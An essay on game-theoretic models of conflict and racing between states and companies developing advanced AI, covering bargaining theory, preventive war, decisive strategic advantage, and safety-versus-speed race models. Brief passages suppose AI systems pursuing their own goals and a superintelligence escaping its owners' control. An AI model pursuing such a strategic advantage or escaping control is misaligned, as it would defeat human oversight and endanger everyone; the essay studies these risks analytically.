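# Conflict between rivals with advanced AI, and the effect of believing oneself first

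## What does it mean to be first, and why would rational rivals fight at all?

Rivals that want the same prize can race for it, bargain over it or attack each other. Political scientists have long studied how states make that choice over territory and weapons, and advanced AI is a new prize. Several American companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on most cognitive tasks. Some people expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans on nearly all of those tasks. If the owner of a superintelligent system could impose its will on everyone else, governments would have a reason to fight over who gets it.

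The rivals in most of this literature are states and the companies that build AI within their borders. A similar problem arises between AI systems that pursue their own goals, and between civilisations that spread from different stars towards the same territory.

An actor in any of these contests may believe that it is ahead, first or alone. A government believes it is ahead when it estimates that its laboratories are a year in front of a foreign competitor's. An AI system might believe it is first if it could do the work of every human researcher and knew of no earlier system that could. A civilisation might believe it is alone if it had searched its galaxy for signals and found none.

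The history of the atomic bomb shows that a country can be first and still ahead without being alone. In 1945 the United States was all three. After the Soviet test of 1949 it was still ahead but no longer alone. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials refused to accept this and wanted further intelligence even after aircraft had collected radioactive samples from the explosion. How much being first matters also depends on the size of the lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that superintelligence has no sharp threshold, so reaching it a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme.

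These beliefs bear on three dangers. The first is an accident caused by haste. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that AI companies already do so. The second is an attack by a rival. Patell and Guest warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a foreign government might attack the United States to stop it from acquiring powerful AI, even if the threat were mainly a matter of perception. They add that the same fear could drive that government to develop its own AI recklessly. The third is an attack by the actor that believes it is ahead, which may want to use its lead before the lead fades.

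*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates both kinds of attack with a hypothetical version of the Cold War. If the United States had fielded a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, Washington would have been tempted to strike before Moscow diversified its forces, and Moscow to strike before Washington did.

The belief that one government has a long lead can make an accident less likely but an attack more likely. A government that is sure of its lead may take more time to test its systems, but a rival that is equally sure of that lead has more reason to attack.

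### Why war is a puzzle

Either kind of attack is harder to explain than it looks, because war destroys things that both sides value. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two rational states do not agree beforehand on whatever outcome the war would produce and avoid the destruction. Many familiar explanations do not answer this question. No world government stops states from using force, and a state may expect to gain from a war, but neither fact explains why the two sides pass up a deal that both would prefer.

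Suppose A and B can divide a prize worth 1 in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will accept any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore do better under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than they would by fighting.

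Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of victory, and a and b are A's and B's losses from the fighting itself, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, here 0.2, which is the total value the war would have destroyed.

If one side becomes stronger, the range of settlements that both prefer to war shifts but does not disappear. If A's chance of victory rose to 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would do better to concede most of the prize than to fight for it. A lead that both sides recognise and that is not about to change therefore explains why a peace would be lopsided, but not why the rivals would fight.

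The size of the prize also matters, because the model measures war's damage as a share of the prize's value. If the prize became ten times as valuable and a war did the same damage, the damage to each side would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the range of deals both sides prefer to war would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61. A very large prize therefore leaves rivals little room for error, but still some.

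Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. Both sides know there is a true probability that A would win, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. And they can divide the prize finely enough to reach a split inside the range.

### Secrets, broken promises and prizes that nobody can split

Rivals may fail to find a deal that both prefer to war because they disagree about who would win. Suppose A still gives itself a 0.6 chance, while B, which has a weapon that A has never heard of, puts its own chance at 0.7. If each expects to lose 0.1 by fighting, A insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, which add up to more than the whole. In general, optimism rules out a deal when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined losses from fighting.

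Fearon adds that ignorance alone cannot explain such a war, since the two sides could tell each other what they know. But each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, because a side that seems stronger gets a better deal, so its rival has little reason to believe its claims. Proving its strength can be dangerous, because a state that reveals how it plans to win helps its rival stop it. The state may then have to run a real risk of war, or even fight one, to show how strong it is. A secret lead in AI could well fit this pattern. A new method of cyberattack, for instance, might lose much of its value once the rival had seen it work.

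An actor that wrongly believes it is alone does not know that a rival exists, which is a more basic gap than not knowing the rival's strength. It sees nobody to bargain with, so it makes no offer. If there is an unobserved third party (an actor that may respond but that the deciding actor has not detected), the first sign of disagreement may come after the prize is gone.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. It explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Private information also doesn't fit Britain's path to war in 1939. British leaders grew more certain of Hitler's aims as the war approached, and they learned that they were unwilling to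 satisfy him. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, regards conditions such as Fearon's as necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether any particular war breaks out remains partly a matter of chance.

Powell emphasizes commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. Suppose that in the original example both sides know that in a year A will finish a system that raises its chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.95. War would then be worth −0.05 to B (0.05 − 0.1), so A could take the whole prize unopposed. Both would do better than in a war today if A left B a permanent share of 0.4, but no authority can hold A to a promise to do so.

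A may be unable to offer B enough in advance to prevent an attack. Suppose both sides value each year a tenth less than the year before it, so that holding the prize forever is worth ten times as much as holding it for one year. Fighting now gives B 0.3 of the permanent prize, which is worth three years of holding it. The most A can credibly offer is the entire prize for the single year before its system is ready. This is less than B gets by fighting, so B attacks.

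This is a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. B attacks because it agrees that A is about to become much stronger; neither side has misjudged the other's strength. Fearon stresses that B need not fear an invasion, only the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A. He considers preventive motives historically more common than the fear of an imminent strike, and he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell finds large, rapid shifts in power behind the other commitment problems as well.

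Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share, and control of the first superintelligence might look like one of them. Fearon doubts that indivisibility alone causes many wars, since rivals can add side payments, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the example, a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for each than war. Powell replies that such deals exist even when the prize is indivisible, and that the difficulty is getting rivals to keep to them, because the loser of the lottery may prefer to fight after all. He therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. This seems right for AI, where the obstacle to sharing the gains from a powerful system would be the difficulty of trusting whoever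 controls it to keep a promise, more than the nature of the gains.

### Striking first out of fear

A pre-emptive attack has a shorter horizon than a preventive one. The attacker thinks its rival is about to strike, so it strikes first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who trusts wrongly may not live to retaliate.

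How much this matters depends on the size of the advantage from moving first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks and 0.55 if it waits for B to attack. A will now stay peaceful only if its share is at least 0.55, and B only if A's share is at most 0.65, so the range of peaceful divisions is half as wide as before. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.45, A needs at least 0.65 but B will accept A having at most 0.55. No peaceful division is then self-enforcing, even though both sides would still prefer many divisions to war.

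Fearon thinks the extreme case is rare. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever the diplomats settled. He finds it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, and so make every other cause of war more dangerous. People often confuse these advantages with those of a weapon that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, but Fearon treats them separately because such a weapon may make cautious states less willing to fight.

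Fear of attack may be enough to start a war. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this at RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. This is the source of the Hobbesian trap, in which two actors who both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will attack first.

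Schelling asked whether such fears multiply between rational players, and his first answer was no. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a war that both start at once 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and being the victim of one −0.5. He then assumed that each side had a known chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 percent on each side, a policy of peace is worth 0.64 to each, while planning to attack a peaceful rival is worth 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 percent, peace is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. Below the tipping point of 50 percent, fear of the other side's fear does not add to the risk of war, because each side can see that the other lacks sufficient reason to attack.

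The result changes when the danger affects how easily each side fires by mistake. A nervous householder is more likely to pull the trigger, which makes the burglar nervous and more likely to shoot too. Armed forces can produce the same spiral without any panic. A state that fears a surprise attack will set its warning system to react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance that a flock of seagulls sets off a retaliation. Its rival is then in greater danger and makes its own system more sensitive. Both would be safer if both relaxed, but neither can easily verify how the other would interpret an alarm. Schelling observes that they have even less incentive to relax when an attack might come from someone else. Awareness of possible third parties could therefore make two known rivals more dangerous to each other.

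Not everyone accepts that rational actors can fall into this trap. Fearon thinks a handful of states could talk their way out if each truly preferred peace as long as the others kept it, and he cites an earlier article in which Powell denied that reciprocal fear produces a spiral between rational adversaries. Schelling's own model supports them when both sides see the risks clearly. The spiral becomes dangerous when there are false alarms and only minutes to decide.

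### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is the prize that would put the most strain on any bargain. It means having enough power to secure one's preferred outcome against all rivals and to keep that position. Patell and Guest use a demanding definition, in which the advantage covers every lever of power and lasts indefinitely. In the example above, A's chance of victory would rise to almost 1 and stay there, and B could expect nothing from any later bargain.

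Experts disagree about whether AI could confer such an advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sets out the case made by those who think it could. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the actor with the best systems improves them fastest, so a small lead grows into one that nobody can close. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons and defences that easily neutralise its opponents. The crucial step is overcoming their nuclear forces, and *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

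The main argument against a lead in AI letting a state disarm its rivals is that they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon makes this argument in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation in the real world. Meanwhile, the intended victim could add decoys or hide more weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, but the threat of nuclear retaliation already makes it secure against invasion by far stronger states. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, likewise describe nuclear deterrence as a key check on technologically superior states.

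Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, that a lead would last. He notes that the American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, and he puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months. Both examples come from ordinary competition, so they are weaker evidence about a period in which AI systems do the research themselves, which is when supporters expect the gap to open. Fearon's objection is harder to answer because it does not depend on the length of the lead. But it applies only to rivals with well-protected nuclear forces, and states without them could still lose a great deal.

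Rivals can act before this dispute is settled. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it has the same motive for a preventive attack as one that is right. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear strike is unlikely even if a leader came to believe it had better odds of success. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis.

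## Does knowing who is ahead make an AI race safer?

A race for advanced AI could end in disaster without any attack, because the winner may have neglected safety to finish first. A team with a long lead can take time to be careful, but only if it knows it is ahead. What its rivals know matters too, since a rival that thinks it can still catch up behaves differently from one that has given up. Formal models of AI races produce conflicting results on whether it is safer for everyone to know who is ahead.

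### A race in which the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work starts from. The paper first appeared as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, then in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu), then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

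From then on, only the winner's safety matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

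The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions. That is a small gain if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it decides nearly every race if they range from 0 to 0.1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the top two. Here Δ (delta) is the capability gap between them, e is their enmity and s is the leader's safety level. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap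 is at least as large as the enmity.

When enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead keeps a safety level of only 0.2, so the race ends in disaster with probability 80 percent. If the leader tried to keep a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with one just under 0.5, which would be better for the follower than the expected payoff of 0.3 from letting the leader win. A leader that is 0.4 ahead keeps a safety level of 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls to 20 percent. The leader's absolute ability doesn't affect this result, so even two brilliant teams take no precautions if they are exactly level.

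### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows any capability, including its own. They thought the last case was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It fits less well now that companies can test one another's products.

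For two teams, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team in that position can be sure that cutting its precautions will make its own AI more dangerous, but the cut will change who wins only if the two teams are almost level, and it can't know whether they are. Once capabilities are public, teams that are almost level know it, and each has a strong reason to take fewer precautions than the other. Teams that are far apart have less reason to cut precautions, but this may add little safety. In the first column, teams without information already take every precaution, so information can only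 make them less safe.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so a reckless winner must be a weak team whose rivals were even weaker. This is rare when capabilities vary widely. With public information, a reckless winner requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, which is more common, so public information is the most dangerous case in the first column. In the second column, where µ and enmity are both low, public information is safer than private information. According to the paper's abstract, danger rises the more the teams know about each other and themselves, but the paper's formulas allow this exception.

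Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are either all public or all unknown. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

### What changes when luck matters

The main objection to these results is that they depend on a sharp cut-off. A team with a score 0.001 higher than its rival's wins everything, so a tiny cut in safety can win a team the whole prize. Research is rarely so predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but lets luck affect who wins. It considers two states and defines a state's performance as its capability minus its safety. The chance that a state wins is 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where k is its lead in performance and m is the decisiveness of the race.

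A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65 percent if it is 6, and 99 percent if it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows which approach will work. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and it was unclear how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast when a bomb would be ready. The United States then spent far more money to speed up the work.

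More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, because each cut in safety does more to improve the chance of winning. Knowing who is ahead can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how decisive it is. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply when they learn they are close. With an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

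Luck improves safety most when capabilities are public, because those races are close. Without luck, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, so the two states perform almost equally. Adding some luck gives each state a nearly even chance of winning. A small cut in safety then no longer guarantees victory, so both states restore their precautions. When capabilities are private, the winner is usually some distance ahead, so a little luck barely changes either state's chances, and weak states keep taking risks.

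The two models disagree about public information because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. If decisiveness becomes infinite, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives the same result, including a leader's safety of Δ/e. The two papers agree that it is safer for teams not to know even their own capabilities than for each to know only its own. Both also find that public information is sometimes safer than private information, though Armstrong and colleagues find this only where µ and enmity are low.

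Advice about openness in AI depends partly on how decisive the race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues concede is hard to measure. They suggest that people who expect rapid and certain progress probably think a race is decisive, so they warn that unfounded hype could make states less careful. Writing in 2023, they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. If progress has become more predictable since then, their model implies that openness about capabilities has become riskier.

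They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. This is probably closer to AI development, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

### Overestimating a rival, and whether to disclose

An actor that overestimates its rival may give up safety unnecessarily. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead. It keeps a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the probability of disaster rises from 20 to 80 percent. The leader gains no advantage from the extra risk. It could have kept a safety level of almost 0.4 and still beaten a follower that took no precautions.

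Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He was bluffing, hoping to persuade the Americans that they could not catch up. But the United States had no way to check the claim, and its air force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The Americans hurried to build their own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to their 40.

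Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest and credible disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented this race. The case only partly supports this. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered its mistake. The number of missiles is also a better measure of the programme's speed than of its safety, which the model is meant to explain.

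Disclosure can also start a race that secrecy would have avoided. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave its own low priority until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, after which the United States launched a satellite within four months. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without starting a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these few cases to illustrate their model, so the cases cannot test it.

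The examples seem to support disclosing a wide gap and concealing a narrow one. But if rivals knew that a state followed this rule, they would take its silence as a sign that the race was close. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model this problem. They treat what each state knows as given, and leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. Secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement to slow down would require, as Armstrong and colleagues mention. But a convincing announcement of a large lead could provoke a preventive attack.

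### Would rivals race at all?

In both of these models, the teams have already entered the race and choose only how carefully to run it. In the RAND research report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether two countries would speed up in the first place. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace, neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss from the added risk.

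Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 10 and reaching it second is worth 2. Two countries that develop at the same pace each have an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 80 percent, which adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to its expected payoff. Both countries suffer the same harm if either or both accelerate. If that harm is below 2.4, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is above 2.4, a country that expects its rival not to accelerate does better by not accelerating either. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it will do so too, because it will suffer the harm either way and can improve its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

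In the repeated version of the model, the two countries keep choosing their pace until AGI arrives. While AGI seems distant, the ordinary profits from careful development can keep both countries at the baseline pace. As its arrival becomes more likely, the final prize matters more, and if the advantage of being first outweighs the risk, cooperation becomes harder to sustain. The two countries are identical and have the same information, so the report cannot show the effect of a lead.

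Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root models the United States and China as starting in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes competition worse, as do the prospect of destabilising "wonder weapons" and the option of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

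Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a preprint, argue that the dangers are already large enough that states are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the assumption that makes a race attractive. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very fast to outpace every competitor, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its owners did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Rivals would also have a reason to attack before the system was finished.

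Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint even to winning, and they call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think inspections need not be perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

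Katzke and Futerman also consider why rivals seldom agree to inspections. An inspector has to see enough to confirm that the other side is complying, but the same access may reveal military secrets. They think this problem would be manageable for superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that outsiders can observe without entering. They admit that control would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

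Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against someone who accepts the premise of a decisive advantage but ignores its dangers. But it depends on how governments see their own interests. A leader who expected to control the system personally might not see concentrated power as a danger. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which fear of a rival outweighs caution. The United States would go ahead with superintelligence if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States held back.

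### Fear of being second

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a preprint, reaches a bleaker conclusion. It models when one of two countries that are about to finish AGI will deploy it. The first to deploy wins the prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deploying it lowers a country's payoff by 1, a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 20, and the prize is worth 5. The expected payoff from deploying first is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1. The expected payoff from letting the rival deploy an equally risky system is −4. Each country would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

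The 20 percent chance of catastrophe is the same whether a country is first or second, so it cancels out when the country compares the two. In this example, a country does better by deploying before its rival whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each country lost 100 in a catastrophe instead of 20, the lower limit would stay at 1.25 and the upper one would rise to 26.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of cases in which countries deploy against their own interests.

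A country that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, deploying first seems to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, that reduction is worth 2, which is more than the cost of deployment. The country would rather be first than second even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Confidence in one's own carefulness thus has the opposite effect from confidence in one's lead, although a company or government may easily hold both beliefs.

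The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival is about to deploy. If both countries could wait, further safety research would make catastrophe less likely, and the harm it would do would again be a reason for patience. Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from one that has not begun, which Abraham and colleagues analyse. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the result describes what happens after trust has failed, so it cannot show that trust was impossible.

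Tan's most practical remedy is to share the prize, so that the country that comes second loses less. In the example, if the second country received about 44 percent of the prize, the two countries would deploy only when doing so was in their joint interest. A fine for unsafe deployment could achieve the same result, but it would have to be twice the loss each country would suffer in a catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay it.

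### What a lead does to each side

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, models when self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence, taking its lead into account. A state that races accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing slows the state somewhat but removes the risk from its own project, and the state may still win if it is far enough ahead.

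Each state compares the harm from a catastrophe with the value of a safe victory, set at 1. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how great that harm must be before each state pauses. The figures are for a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays only a small part.

| | States are level | Leader is 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | any cost |
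| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the leader more cautious and the follower more reckless. Whether the race becomes safer depends on how harmful a catastrophe would be. If the harm is set at 5, two evenly matched states face a trust dilemma, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to. With a gap of 0.2 between them, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then does best to pause as well. If the harm is set at 3, evenly matched states might both pause, but with the same gap the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

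In that case, the leader's pause still lowers the overall risk of catastrophe to about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both states race. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent, but only the follower can now cause a catastrophe, so the risk is 15 percent of 38 percent.

Roussel and colleagues find that fear of catastrophe can stop a race, while Tan finds that it cannot, because they make different assumptions about what happens when a country holds back. In Tan's model, holding back only lets the rival take the same risk. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume that one accelerating country is enough to impose the full harm on both. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses can still win and deploy a safe system. The leader is more likely to do this, so it gains more from caution.

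Their model also assumes, optimistically, that pausing removes all risk from a state's own project. They describe the variable for luck as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always succeeds in their equations, so the variable measures how unpredictable the winner is. It is much like decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Greater unpredictability encourages both states to pause. Doubling it lowers the highest threshold for states that are level from 8.9 to 2.2.

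Roussel and colleagues believe a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good.

### When a believed lead buys caution

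States act on the gap they believe exists, which may differ from the real one. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier, but one can use their thresholds to work out the effect of mistaken beliefs. Suppose the cost of catastrophe is 2 and two states are level. If both know this, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. If each wrongly believes it is 0.2 ahead, both pause even without trust, and if each wrongly believes it is 0.2 behind, both race. Overconfidence may therefore lead states to slow down in a technology race, even though it can prevent a settlement in Fearon's bargaining model.

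A lead that both sides believe in is less reassuring. If the two evenly matched states in this example agreed that one of them was 0.2 ahead, the supposed leader would pause and the supposed follower would race. A government that advertised its lead to calm the race could therefore make its rival more reckless, unless the gap was wide enough, or a catastrophe bad enough, to make the rival give up.

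The risk also depends on what the follower thinks the leader believes. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead but thinks it is 0.4 ahead keeps a safety level of 0.8. A follower that understands the mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the probability of disaster is about 30 percent, much lower than the 80 percent if both knew the true gap. But a follower that expects the leader to know the truth will cut its safety to 0.1. It then wins by far more than it needed to, and the probability of disaster is 90 percent.

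Believing that it is ahead is most likely to make a competitor more cautious when it thinks the gap is large compared with what it would lose by coming second. It also helps if the follower would share in the leader's success, because the follower then has less reason to take desperate risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap reduces risk when enmity between the rivals is low but increases it when enmity is high. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger gap never makes the race more dangerous.

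The leader must also expect its lead to last until its safety work is finished. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy AGI for a long time, the leader could ignore the competition and wait until deployment was worth the risk. This argument is informal, because Tan's equations don't include a gap between the two countries. Tan also acknowledges that the same monitoring would eventually show the follower that the leader was about to finish, and that the follower might then deploy an unsafe system before it lost the chance.

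## Does a lead invite an attack?

A follower that is losing a race may attack before the leader's system is ready, because it cannot trust the leader to share the gains afterwards. Powell showed that this can happen even if the two sides know everything about each other, provided power is about to shift far and fast enough.

### How large and how fast a shift has to be

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, with no final year. As before, each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. Either state can start a war. The winner gets the prize for good, and the war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction of the prize, but a flat loss keeps the arithmetic simple. The two states are evenly matched today. Next year the leader will finish an AI system that permanently raises its chance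 of victory to 0.9.

If the follower attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, which is worth 4.0 in total. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, to keep the peace. From next year, the leader could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves the follower at most 0.2 a year, which is worth 2 next year and 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, which is less than 4.0, so the follower attacks.

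The leader would get 7.2 from peace on these terms and 4.0 from war, so it would be willing to give up the further 1.2 needed to match what the follower can get by fighting. But nobody could hold the leader to a promise to do so next year.

A deal is possible if the shift is smaller. If the AI system raised the leader's chance of victory to only 0.6, waiting could be worth 5.5 to the follower, compared with an expected 4.0 from war. With these numbers, the follower prefers war once it expects the leader's chance to rise above about 0.77.

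Whether the follower attacks depends on how fast the leader's chance rises, as well as how far. Suppose it still rose to 0.9, but in four equal yearly steps. The leader could then give up the whole prize for four years, because it would expect to do much better afterwards. Waiting could be worth about 4.75 to the follower, so it would not attack.

Under Powell's general condition, war breaks out if what the leader could secure by fighting next year, discounted to today, exceeds what it could secure by fighting this year by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the first example, each side could secure 4 by fighting this year, and the leader could secure 8 next year. The shift is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, while peace saves only 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, so war breaks out. If the leader's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, the shift would be 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5, and the peace would hold.

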